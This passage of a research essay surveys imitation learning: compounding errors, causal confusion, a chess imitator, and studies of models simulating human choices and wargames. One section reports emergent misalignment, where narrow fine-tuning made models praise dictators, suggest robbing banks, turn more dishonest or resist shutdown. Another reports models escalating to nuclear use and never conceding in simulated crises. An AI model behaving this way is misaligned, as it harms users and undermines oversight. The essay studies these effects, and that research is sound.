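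More complicated imitators can avoid exponential growth in their errors. One method is action chunking, in which the system commits to several actions at once and carries them out without checking the situation in between. On a stable machine, errors can fade during that time instead of feeding into the next decision. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, a diffusion policy did better than plain behavior cloning, and adding chunking improved it further. The task is contrived, however, as shown by the fact that sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy. Demonstrations that vary enough to cover situations near the usual path also prevent the problem. If the machine is unstable, though, on some tasks no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential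 growth.

These results concern the worst tasks mathematicians could construct. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it directly. But each token it chooses becomes part of the input for its next choice, so its errors compound in a different way.

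Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were just as susceptible to the errors in them.

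A faithful imitator of human writing might well behave like this, because a page with several wrong sums is more likely than a clean page to contain another. Unlike the kart at the edge of the track, a model trained to predict text can do the next sum correctly, but it may still make another mistake because its earlier ones have led it to imitate a careless writer.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained them to reason this way, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before. They also point out that these models' input leaves out their earlier reasoning, so they treat each turn more independently. The second explanation has some support, since removing the earlier turns also helped ordinary models.

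### Learning from the results of its own actions

DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer questions throughout training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tried to do without one. They used language agents, which are language models that click on web pages, call software tools or give commands in a simulated house. In each situation in the demonstrations, the agent proposed several actions that the demonstrator hadn't taken, carried them out, and recorded what happened, without anyone scoring the results.

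The researchers used these records in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the result of each action, such as the error message after entering an invalid date, and then learned from the demonstrations as usual. In the second, the model compared the results, wrote an explanation of why the demonstrator's action was better, and learned to produce both the explanation and the action. In one example, an agent shopping with a $20 limit explains that a $30 red shirt is the right color but over budget.

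Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight test environments. They also did better on tasks that differed from the training tasks, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| Unfamiliar tasks | Plain imitation | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld), % solved | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Tool use with missing tools or information, or long inputs (BFCLv3), % solved | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
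| Answering questions by searching (SearchQA), F1 score | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

Across the three models tested, the gains on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.7 to 14.8 points, with the largest in the simulated house. There, the plain imitator scored 17 points lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, while the model that had learned to predict results scored only 8 points lower. The tool-use scores stayed very low, so seeing the results of its actions did little to help an agent that lacked a tool it needed.

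Seeing the results of alternative actions did matter, however. When the model wrote explanations of the demonstrator's actions without trying the alternatives, its success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 47.3 to 25.0 percent. Explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2 percent. But the method only explores one step away from situations the demonstrator visited, so the model gets no direct experience of situations further away.

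### Why a slip is easier to fix than a new situation

A person can take over a kart at the edge of the track, steer it back, and see immediately whether that worked. The imitator lacks an example only because the person never drove to the edge. Compounding error is therefore a problem of missing examples, which engineers can collect with enough time and access to the demonstrator.

Engineers could follow the same procedure for a message from another civilization by showing an astronomer a simulated message, asking her what to do, and adding her answer to the dataset. But her answer would be an untested opinion, because nobody has seen what happens after someone replies to such a message or stays silent. An imitator that asks for help when unsure would have the same problem, since the person it asked would also be guessing.

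People can give poor answers even about ordinary tasks when they don't see the results. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) notes that in many methods like DAgger, people suggest corrections afterward without seeing what those corrections would have done. *HG-DAgger* (2018) argues that this is a serious weakness, because people need feedback from a machine to control it well. With a robot, engineers can carry out the suggestion and let the person try again. Nobody can test a reply to an alien civilization this way, and an agent that practiced in a simulator would learn only how the simulator's designers imagined the aliens would respond.

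A reply also can't be taken back, so a wrong one might be impossible for any demonstrator to recover from. DAgger's guarantee would offer little protection here, because it compares the imitator with the demonstrator. An imitator that perfectly reproduced the astronomer's guess would satisfy the guarantee even if the guess was disastrous.

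## What decides an imitator's behavior where it has no examples

Suppose a driving system describes each crossing by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is green and whether a pedestrian is waiting. That makes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible crossings. If the records show whether the motorist drove or stopped at 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could go either way, so $2^{24}$ different rules, or nearly 17 million, agree with every record. A real system takes in camera images or pages of text, so its records leave out far more than 24 cases.

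Training still ends with one network that computes one rule. The learner's inductive bias determines which rule, and nothing guarantees that it is the one the demonstrator was following. A Bayesian imitator would instead keep many rules that fit the examples and weigh them.

### Where the bias comes from

An imitator's behavior where it has no examples depends partly on its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that stays fixed while training adjusts the numbers. The architecture makes some rules easier to represent than others. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) describe a conjecture about the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The conjecture is that a transformer will extend a procedure correctly to longer inputs if the procedure can be written as a short program in a language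 built from the transformer's basic operations. A procedure that needs a long program may fit the training data just as well but fail on longer inputs.

The training procedure matters too, including its random starting point and when engineers stop it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares copies of a language model saved at different points in one training run. The copies swing between ways of generalizing, and one may rely on memorized patterns in a test where another doesn't. Averaging five consecutive copies of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did not remove the swings.

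With more varied data, an imitator's behavior depends less on the bias, as the card game with changing values for picture cards showed. More varied prompts and written reasoning can also change which rule a model learns.

The last source is earlier training. The text a language model learned from before fine-tuning contains strong associations, for example between how people write about economics and how they write about crime. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can shift the model along one of these associations much more easily than it can create a new one.

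### Copying an accident of the demonstrations

The wrong rule often relies on something that happened to accompany the right action. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will still grasp the cup whenever the bowl is beside it, so nobody will notice the mistake until someone moves the bowl.

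*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a worse version, in which the misleading feature is an effect of the action. For example, a network might learn to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded braking very well. But a network that follows this rule on the road never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

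Real systems can make this mistake without a dashboard light, because a record of the car's recent movement also reveals what the driver was just doing. If a driver changes action in one video frame out of fifty, a rule that repeats the previous action is right 98 percent of the time, but it never brakes for a pedestrian. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where one imitator saw the car's recent path and another did not. The first predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

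To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Each of the $2^n$ subsets of *n* inputs corresponds to a guess about what the demonstrator was responding to. They then either ran the resulting policies and measured the reward, or asked the demonstrator what to do in situations where the policies disagreed most. Both methods worked, but they needed information that wasn't in the original recordings.

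*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measured which accidental features of the demonstrations imitators depend on. A simulated robot pushes colored blocks around a flat workspace. For each of eight tasks, people gave ten demonstrations from one fixed starting arrangement. The researchers then tested the imitators while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. A robot that did nothing would score 0, and a perfect demonstrator would score 1.

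| Change from the demonstrations | Average score, behavior cloning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Objects shifted slightly | 0.56 |
| New shapes | 0.52 |
| New colors | 0.39 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 |

Some robots froze or went the wrong way when a block had a new color. In one task, the robot drove through much the same arc wherever it started.

Toyer and colleagues also tried to give the imitator better biases. Training on shifted, rotated and recolored copies of the images raised the score for slightly shifted objects from 0.37 to 0.56, but the score for new layouts only from 0.12 to 0.14. Camera view made more difference for new layouts. Imitators scored 0.14 with a view centered on the robot and 0.04 with a fixed view of the whole workspace. In a task where the robot had to drive into a marked region, the robot-centered imitators tended to turn until the region was straight ahead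 and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. The fixed-view imitators often spun in place or got stuck in a corner.

These were small networks with ten demonstrations each, but much larger models make the same kind of mistake. Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open language model with published training data. About 250 of its fine-tuning examples correct a false premise, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. Those examples fit both "deny false claims about inventions" and "deny any claim about an invention phrased like this". The finished model sometimes followed the second rule and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It made this mistake less often when the researchers retrained it with fewer such denials or with added examples that confirmed true claims.

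### A chess imitator on unfamiliar boards

Researchers can use chess to separate two things an imitator might carry into a new situation, the rules of the game and the skill of playing it well. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, on more than 500 million positions from online games, each paired with the move Stockfish rated best. The network received only the current board and output a move, and nothing prevented that move from being illegal.

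Before training, the researchers removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as boards with three white queens. They also tested the network on shuffled starting positions, including those of Chess960, a variant that rearranges the back row. The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks. The researchers used a newer version of Stockfish to evaluate the network's moves.

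| Positions | Legal moves, % | Stockfish's first choice, % | In Stockfish's top ten, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
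| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network clearly learned more than a list of positions. It learned how the pieces move, and its only illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields the king.

The figures for move quality are harder to interpret. A puzzle usually has only one good move, so matching Stockfish there is a fair test, and the network did almost as well on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones. A starting position has many reasonable moves, which explains the low rate of exact matches. But it also has at most about 20 legal moves, so it is easy to pick one of Stockfish's top ten. Whole games are a better measure. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six at standard chess and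 fifth at Chess960.

It did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time but finished last against five weakened versions of an engine designed for chess variants. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colors, since its results table shows 205 losses as Black and no draws.

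Mészáros and colleagues say that the network, when playing Black, learned that capturing pieces is an advantage. But it was not trained on Horde and had no information that the goal had changed. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network was probably still playing as it had learned to there, which happened to suit Horde.

The rules carried over better than the strategy. A likely reason is that a knight moves the same way on every board, so every training position with a knight helps teach that rule. But whether a knight move is good depends on what happens several moves later. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to find out, while the network relies on patterns it learned on ordinary boards.

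Against human players, however, the network's drop from standard chess to Chess960 was much smaller than in the tournaments. On the chess site Lichess, its rating was higher than those of 48.5 percent of players at standard chess and 42.9 percent at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so they too play worse when the pieces are shuffled. But at Horde, the network's rating was higher than those of only 8.4 percent of players.

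The demonstrator here was Stockfish, an engine with one fixed goal that could supply a move for each of half a billion positions. People are less consistent and supply far fewer examples, so an imitator of human judgment might extrapolate less well. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because it can only play for checkmate, so in that game the network had no Stockfish move to copy.

### Bad code and bad advice

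A language model's earlier training can produce stranger results. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. In effect, the model was learning to imitate a programmer who leaves security holes. The examples did not show how such a programmer would talk about politics, boredom or money.

The model's answers on these subjects changed anyway. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect emergent misalignment, found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight questions they had selected and in 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't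 explain what the model learned.

Emergent misalignment can also arise from training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so imitation isn't the only cause.

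Here, too, several rules fit the data. "Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" have the same loss when every example is about cars. Soligo and others found that training reaches the general rule more easily than the narrow one, and that the general rule is more stable, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Developers would instead expect the narrow rule, because the model had already learned to behave well on other subjects and nothing in the new data contradicts that. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on bad financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that fit the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere.

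### Why the broad rule might be easier

A popular explanation is that the model already represents many kinds of author, and that fine-tuning shifts its persona, the character it has learned to produce when it writes as an assistant, toward whichever kind would have written the examples. An assistant that provides insecure code without warning the user resembles the villains in the training text more than it resembles an honest helper. Those villains also give bad advice about money, so a model fine-tuned on insecure code would tend to give bad financial advice too, even if none of the fine-tuning examples were about money.

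Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They broke its internal activity into millions of features, each a direction associated with some kind of text, and looked for ones that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening one of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

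Nadaf tested whether this machinery exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment does not show that developers could teach that behavior without the misalignment. In Nadaf's training runs on code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain insecure code, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o did not appear in this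 smaller model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation because it describes the model too much like a person. It argues that the effect is ordinary generalization, and that researchers can predict it for a given dataset from how the model represents text before fine-tuning. The two views may be more similar than they seem, since both attribute the effect to structure left by earlier training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, regard the question as open because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data. They compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, which an explanation that predicts only the overall rate would miss.

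Other results suggest that models often don't learn the broad rule. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds, and only two showed the effect both times. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Three others showed it in one run but not the other, so which rule they learned depended partly on chance in the training procedure.

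The misalignment also came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, learned 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code in the first 8 of 40 training steps, with no detectable harm to its other behavior. Across all the runs that showed misalignment, stopping before it appeared kept an average of 93 percent of the skill. An easier rule ought to appear first, so this is evidence against the idea that the broad rule is simply easier to learn. Perhaps a narrow rule gets most of the examples right, and the model shifts to the broad one as training reduces the remaining loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues usually saw more misalignment as the training loss fell, which would fit this explanation.

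Recovery can also be quick. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests caution about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to repair a model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

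### Harmless examples with broad effects

In December 2025 Betley and another group of colleagues reported that the examples don't have to be bad. They called this weird generalization. In one case, described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The persona explanation fits this well. Most people who used those names lived long ago, so a model imitating the likely author would also answer other questions like someone from that time.

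In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found the same pattern with political views. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning but factually defensible answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose. The model's answers also moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. Its answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

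When the researchers asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the original model never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave one in 28 percent of samples, and a model trained on 100 answers about music, in the voice of a conservative country fan, gave one in 51 percent.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt without fine-tuning it. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but much less. This suggests that the original model already had the association and that fine-tuning strengthened it.

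An imitator that extends its examples in this way may be making a reasonable guess about a human author. People who favor low taxes are more likely than others to favor tough sentencing, so someone's economic views are evidence about their other views. But the guess can be wrong about the actual demonstrator. A stronger language model wrote the economics answers at the researchers' request, and GPT-4o wrote the bad car advice. The bigoted economist and the bank-robbing mechanic that the fine-tuned models in effect imitated did not exist.

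It would help if developers could predict such effects. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way, and found 6,575 of them. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Real products have had similar problems. For example, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

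Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the side effect from a list of eight. Many datasets had several side effects, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was a side effect of two-thirds of the datasets.

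The search used a very small model, but 72 percent of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. Different models therefore seem to share much of their bias. Many of the effects were modest, though, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same dataset again.

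## How closely language models match people in unfamiliar situations

A language model gets much of its bias from reading what people wrote, so it may often act as a person would even where it has no example to copy. Researchers can test this in any new situation they can put people into. They design a new experiment, run it on people and on the model, and compare the choices. The model must not have read about the experiment, because then it might just repeat published results.

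If an imitator is meant to reproduce the range of human responses, the test has to check whether it does so, not just whether it matches the average. Suppose researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they favored replying to a message from another civilization, and half answered 1 while the other half answered 7. A model that always answered 4 would match the average exactly while giving an answer that no person gave.

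### An imitator trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote each session out as text, with the instructions, the keys the person pressed and what happened next. They made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, computing the loss only on the people's responses. This is behavior cloning, with no reward for doing well at the tasks.

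They first tested Centaur on people it had not seen, in experiments it had. Three further tests used experiments that they had left out of the fine-tuning data:

- **A new story.** In the "two-step task", people pick a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. The test version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.
- **A new structure.** People chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. The closest experiments in the training data had two.
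- **A new domain.** People answered logic questions based on the American law school admission test. The training data included other kinds of reasoning but no logic.

Binz and colleagues report the average loss per response. A loss of 0.44 means the model typically assigned a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64 percent, to the choice the person made. The table converts all their results this way.

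| Test | Centaur, % | Llama before fine-tuning, % | Psychologists' model of the task, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| New story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| New structure | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| New domain | 19 | 15 | none available |

The rows can't be compared with each other because some experiments offered more options than others. But within each row, Centaur predicted people's choices best. With three options, the psychologists' model did little better than random guessing, which would score 33 percent.

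The magic carpets and the third option are only mildly novel. Centaur's training data included similar tasks with fewer than three options and with more. All three test experiments were new to the fine-tuning, but they appeared in journals between 2020 and 2022, before Meta released Llama 3.1, so Llama's training data may have included descriptions of them. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports six more unfamiliar experiments, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur predicted people well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so less consistently.

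Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person unaided, because the model sees the person's real choices at each step and its errors don't build up. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, with its own choices as input. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89), against 52.8 (2.90) for people. In the spaceship task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, others work out which spaceship leads where, and others do a bit of both. Centaur's runs included all these types. This is good evidence that an imitator can reproduce human variety, but both games were in its training data.

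### Matching choices without matching the process

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the most basic criticism of Centaur. It argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, so it cannot be the unified theory of the mind that its makers hope it will lead to. The same method could model any behavior, including behavior that no human produced.

One result from Binz and colleagues seems to contradict the critics. In one experiment, participants had to predict other players' moves in economic games. Centaur, in the participant's role, was right 64 percent of the time about human players but only 35 percent of the time about artificial ones, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. This shows that Centaur learned a human weakness from human data. The critics' point was that the method would learn something else from other data, and this result doesn't rule that out.

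Response times provide some evidence about whether Centaur's process resembles people's. People generally take longer to choose when several options seem about equally likely. In nearly 4 million response times, a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 58 percent of the variation, compared with 40 percent for Llama and 38 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur therefore seems to be more uncertain about the choices people find hard, although many different processes could produce that pattern. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did.

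*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training dataset carefully. This matters for any imitator, because a model that matches people's choices through a different process may match them across a whole set of experiments and then diverge, as the two driving rules did at the dark traffic light. The earlier matches give little indication of where it will diverge.

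### Predicting experiments before anyone publishes them

Researchers can rule out memorized results more firmly by using experiments published after a model's training ended. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with almost 120,000 participants. A typical experiment shows people different messages and measures how their answers change. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different people under each condition, then used the differences between conditions to predict the real effects.

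GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the studies' results, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still similar to the correlation for experts' forecasts.

GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. It predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. It was also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

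*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave newer models a stricter test. The models read researchers' registered study plans and directly forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cutoffs. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, so half of its forecasts were off by less than about a twentieth of the usual variation between people. Its mean error was larger, at 0.093, which suggests that a minority of forecasts missed badly. The forecasts were still much better than assuming no effect or the average effect of the other papers.

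These results are impressive for average effects, but a model can get the average right and the spread of responses wrong. Predicting what people will do is also different from behaving as they would. For example, a model might correctly predict that people will fall for a trick without falling for it itself.

Fine-tuning can help models match the spread of human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were not in the training data, the best model matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better than it did before fine-tuning.

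Human results also allow researchers to correct a model's errors. They can halve GPT-4's predicted effects only because comparisons with 70 experiments on real participants showed that it doubles them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones. For a message from another civilization, researchers would have no human results and no reason to expect the same correction to work.

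### Digital twins of individuals

Some companies now sell digital twins, language models that simulate particular people. In one early test, twins based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people later reproduced their own answers. But this and other early tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the models may have read about.

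In a harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a digital twin of each participant by putting the person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences into GPT-4.1's prompt. The participants and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The researchers also tried giving the model less information about each person.

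| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. This is a forgiving measure. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that always answered 4 would score about 0.71. Correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0.2 is weak. On average, twins given a person's answers to hundreds of questions were barely more accurate than twins given only the person's age, income, politics and a few other facts.

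The twins also differed from each other less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the answers the same model gave with no information about anyone than to those of the person it was simulating.

People tend to stay with the option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the twins had probably learned the classic result from their training data. If so, a model can look more human than it is when researchers test it on a famous experiment.

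In the other studies, the twins did worse than average on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. They were most accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. They also answered factual questions perfectly where real participants made mistakes.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality questionnaires. Models could get a low average error by staying near the population average, without capturing the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

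The models Peng and colleagues tested could tell people apart only slightly, so an imitator built on them would probably drift back toward a generic person. This is a problem if the imitator has to pick one person and keep to that person's decisions, as an imitator of American presidents would have had to in 1861.

### A crisis with an AI weapon

Most of these experiments are about ordinary life, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is about a military crisis. The researchers had 214 national-security experts play in 48 teams and compared them with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

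In the fictional crisis, set in 2026, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first advises the president and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans a response. Teams had 21 possible actions over the two moves. Each model, instructed to simulate human players accurately, wrote a discussion among six team members and then chose the team's actions.

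GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched people on fewer actions. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

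The models also followed a cautious first move with aggressive actions more often than the human teams did. Among human teams that had taken de-escalatory actions, 65 percent took aggressive ones in the second move, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, though, the human figure could be off by about 14 points either way.

The simulated players showed almost none of the variety found among people. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to what their teams did. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players must discuss to reach agreement didn't help. Longer discussions made the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and closer to the human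 level, so part of the measured resemblance depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

The experts were extrapolating too, since nobody had yet managed a crisis like this one. They also knew that no one would die if they got it wrong. A model that matched them perfectly would therefore show how experts play a wargame. That is some evidence of what they would do in a real crisis, but they might act differently if lives were at stake.

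### Nuclear crises with no human players

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much newer models but had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game for each model against itself. On each turn, both sides privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to be true. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

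| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, % of games | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further, % | Reached all-out nuclear war, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The last column covers only three cases. Two were GPT-5.2's, and both came from the simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. The third was Gemini's and was deliberate.

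In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games against other models. In some games, its opponents had predicted restraint based on its earlier behavior and failed to predict the change.

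Payne describes these rates of nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Cuban missile crisis ended with concessions from both sides. But unlike players in a game, real leaders expect to die in a nuclear war. Human players under the same rules might also have escalated, so the study cannot show how far the models differ from people.

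Payne's study does show that the models cannot all be close to the same human distribution. On its scale, which runs up to 1,000, the median of the highest levels GPT-5.2 reached in open-ended games was 175, while Claude's was around 850. If human players fell near one of these, the other model would be a poor imitation of them. The rules alone are also unlikely to explain why no model ever made a concession, since one side was losing in every game. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

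### Imitation or later training

Centaur and the model that Kolluri and colleagues trained provide the best evidence here about imitation, because they were fine-tuned only to copy human responses. The digital twins and the wargame players were commercial models also trained with reinforcement learning, so where they differ from people, the cause could be either imitation or reinforcement learning.

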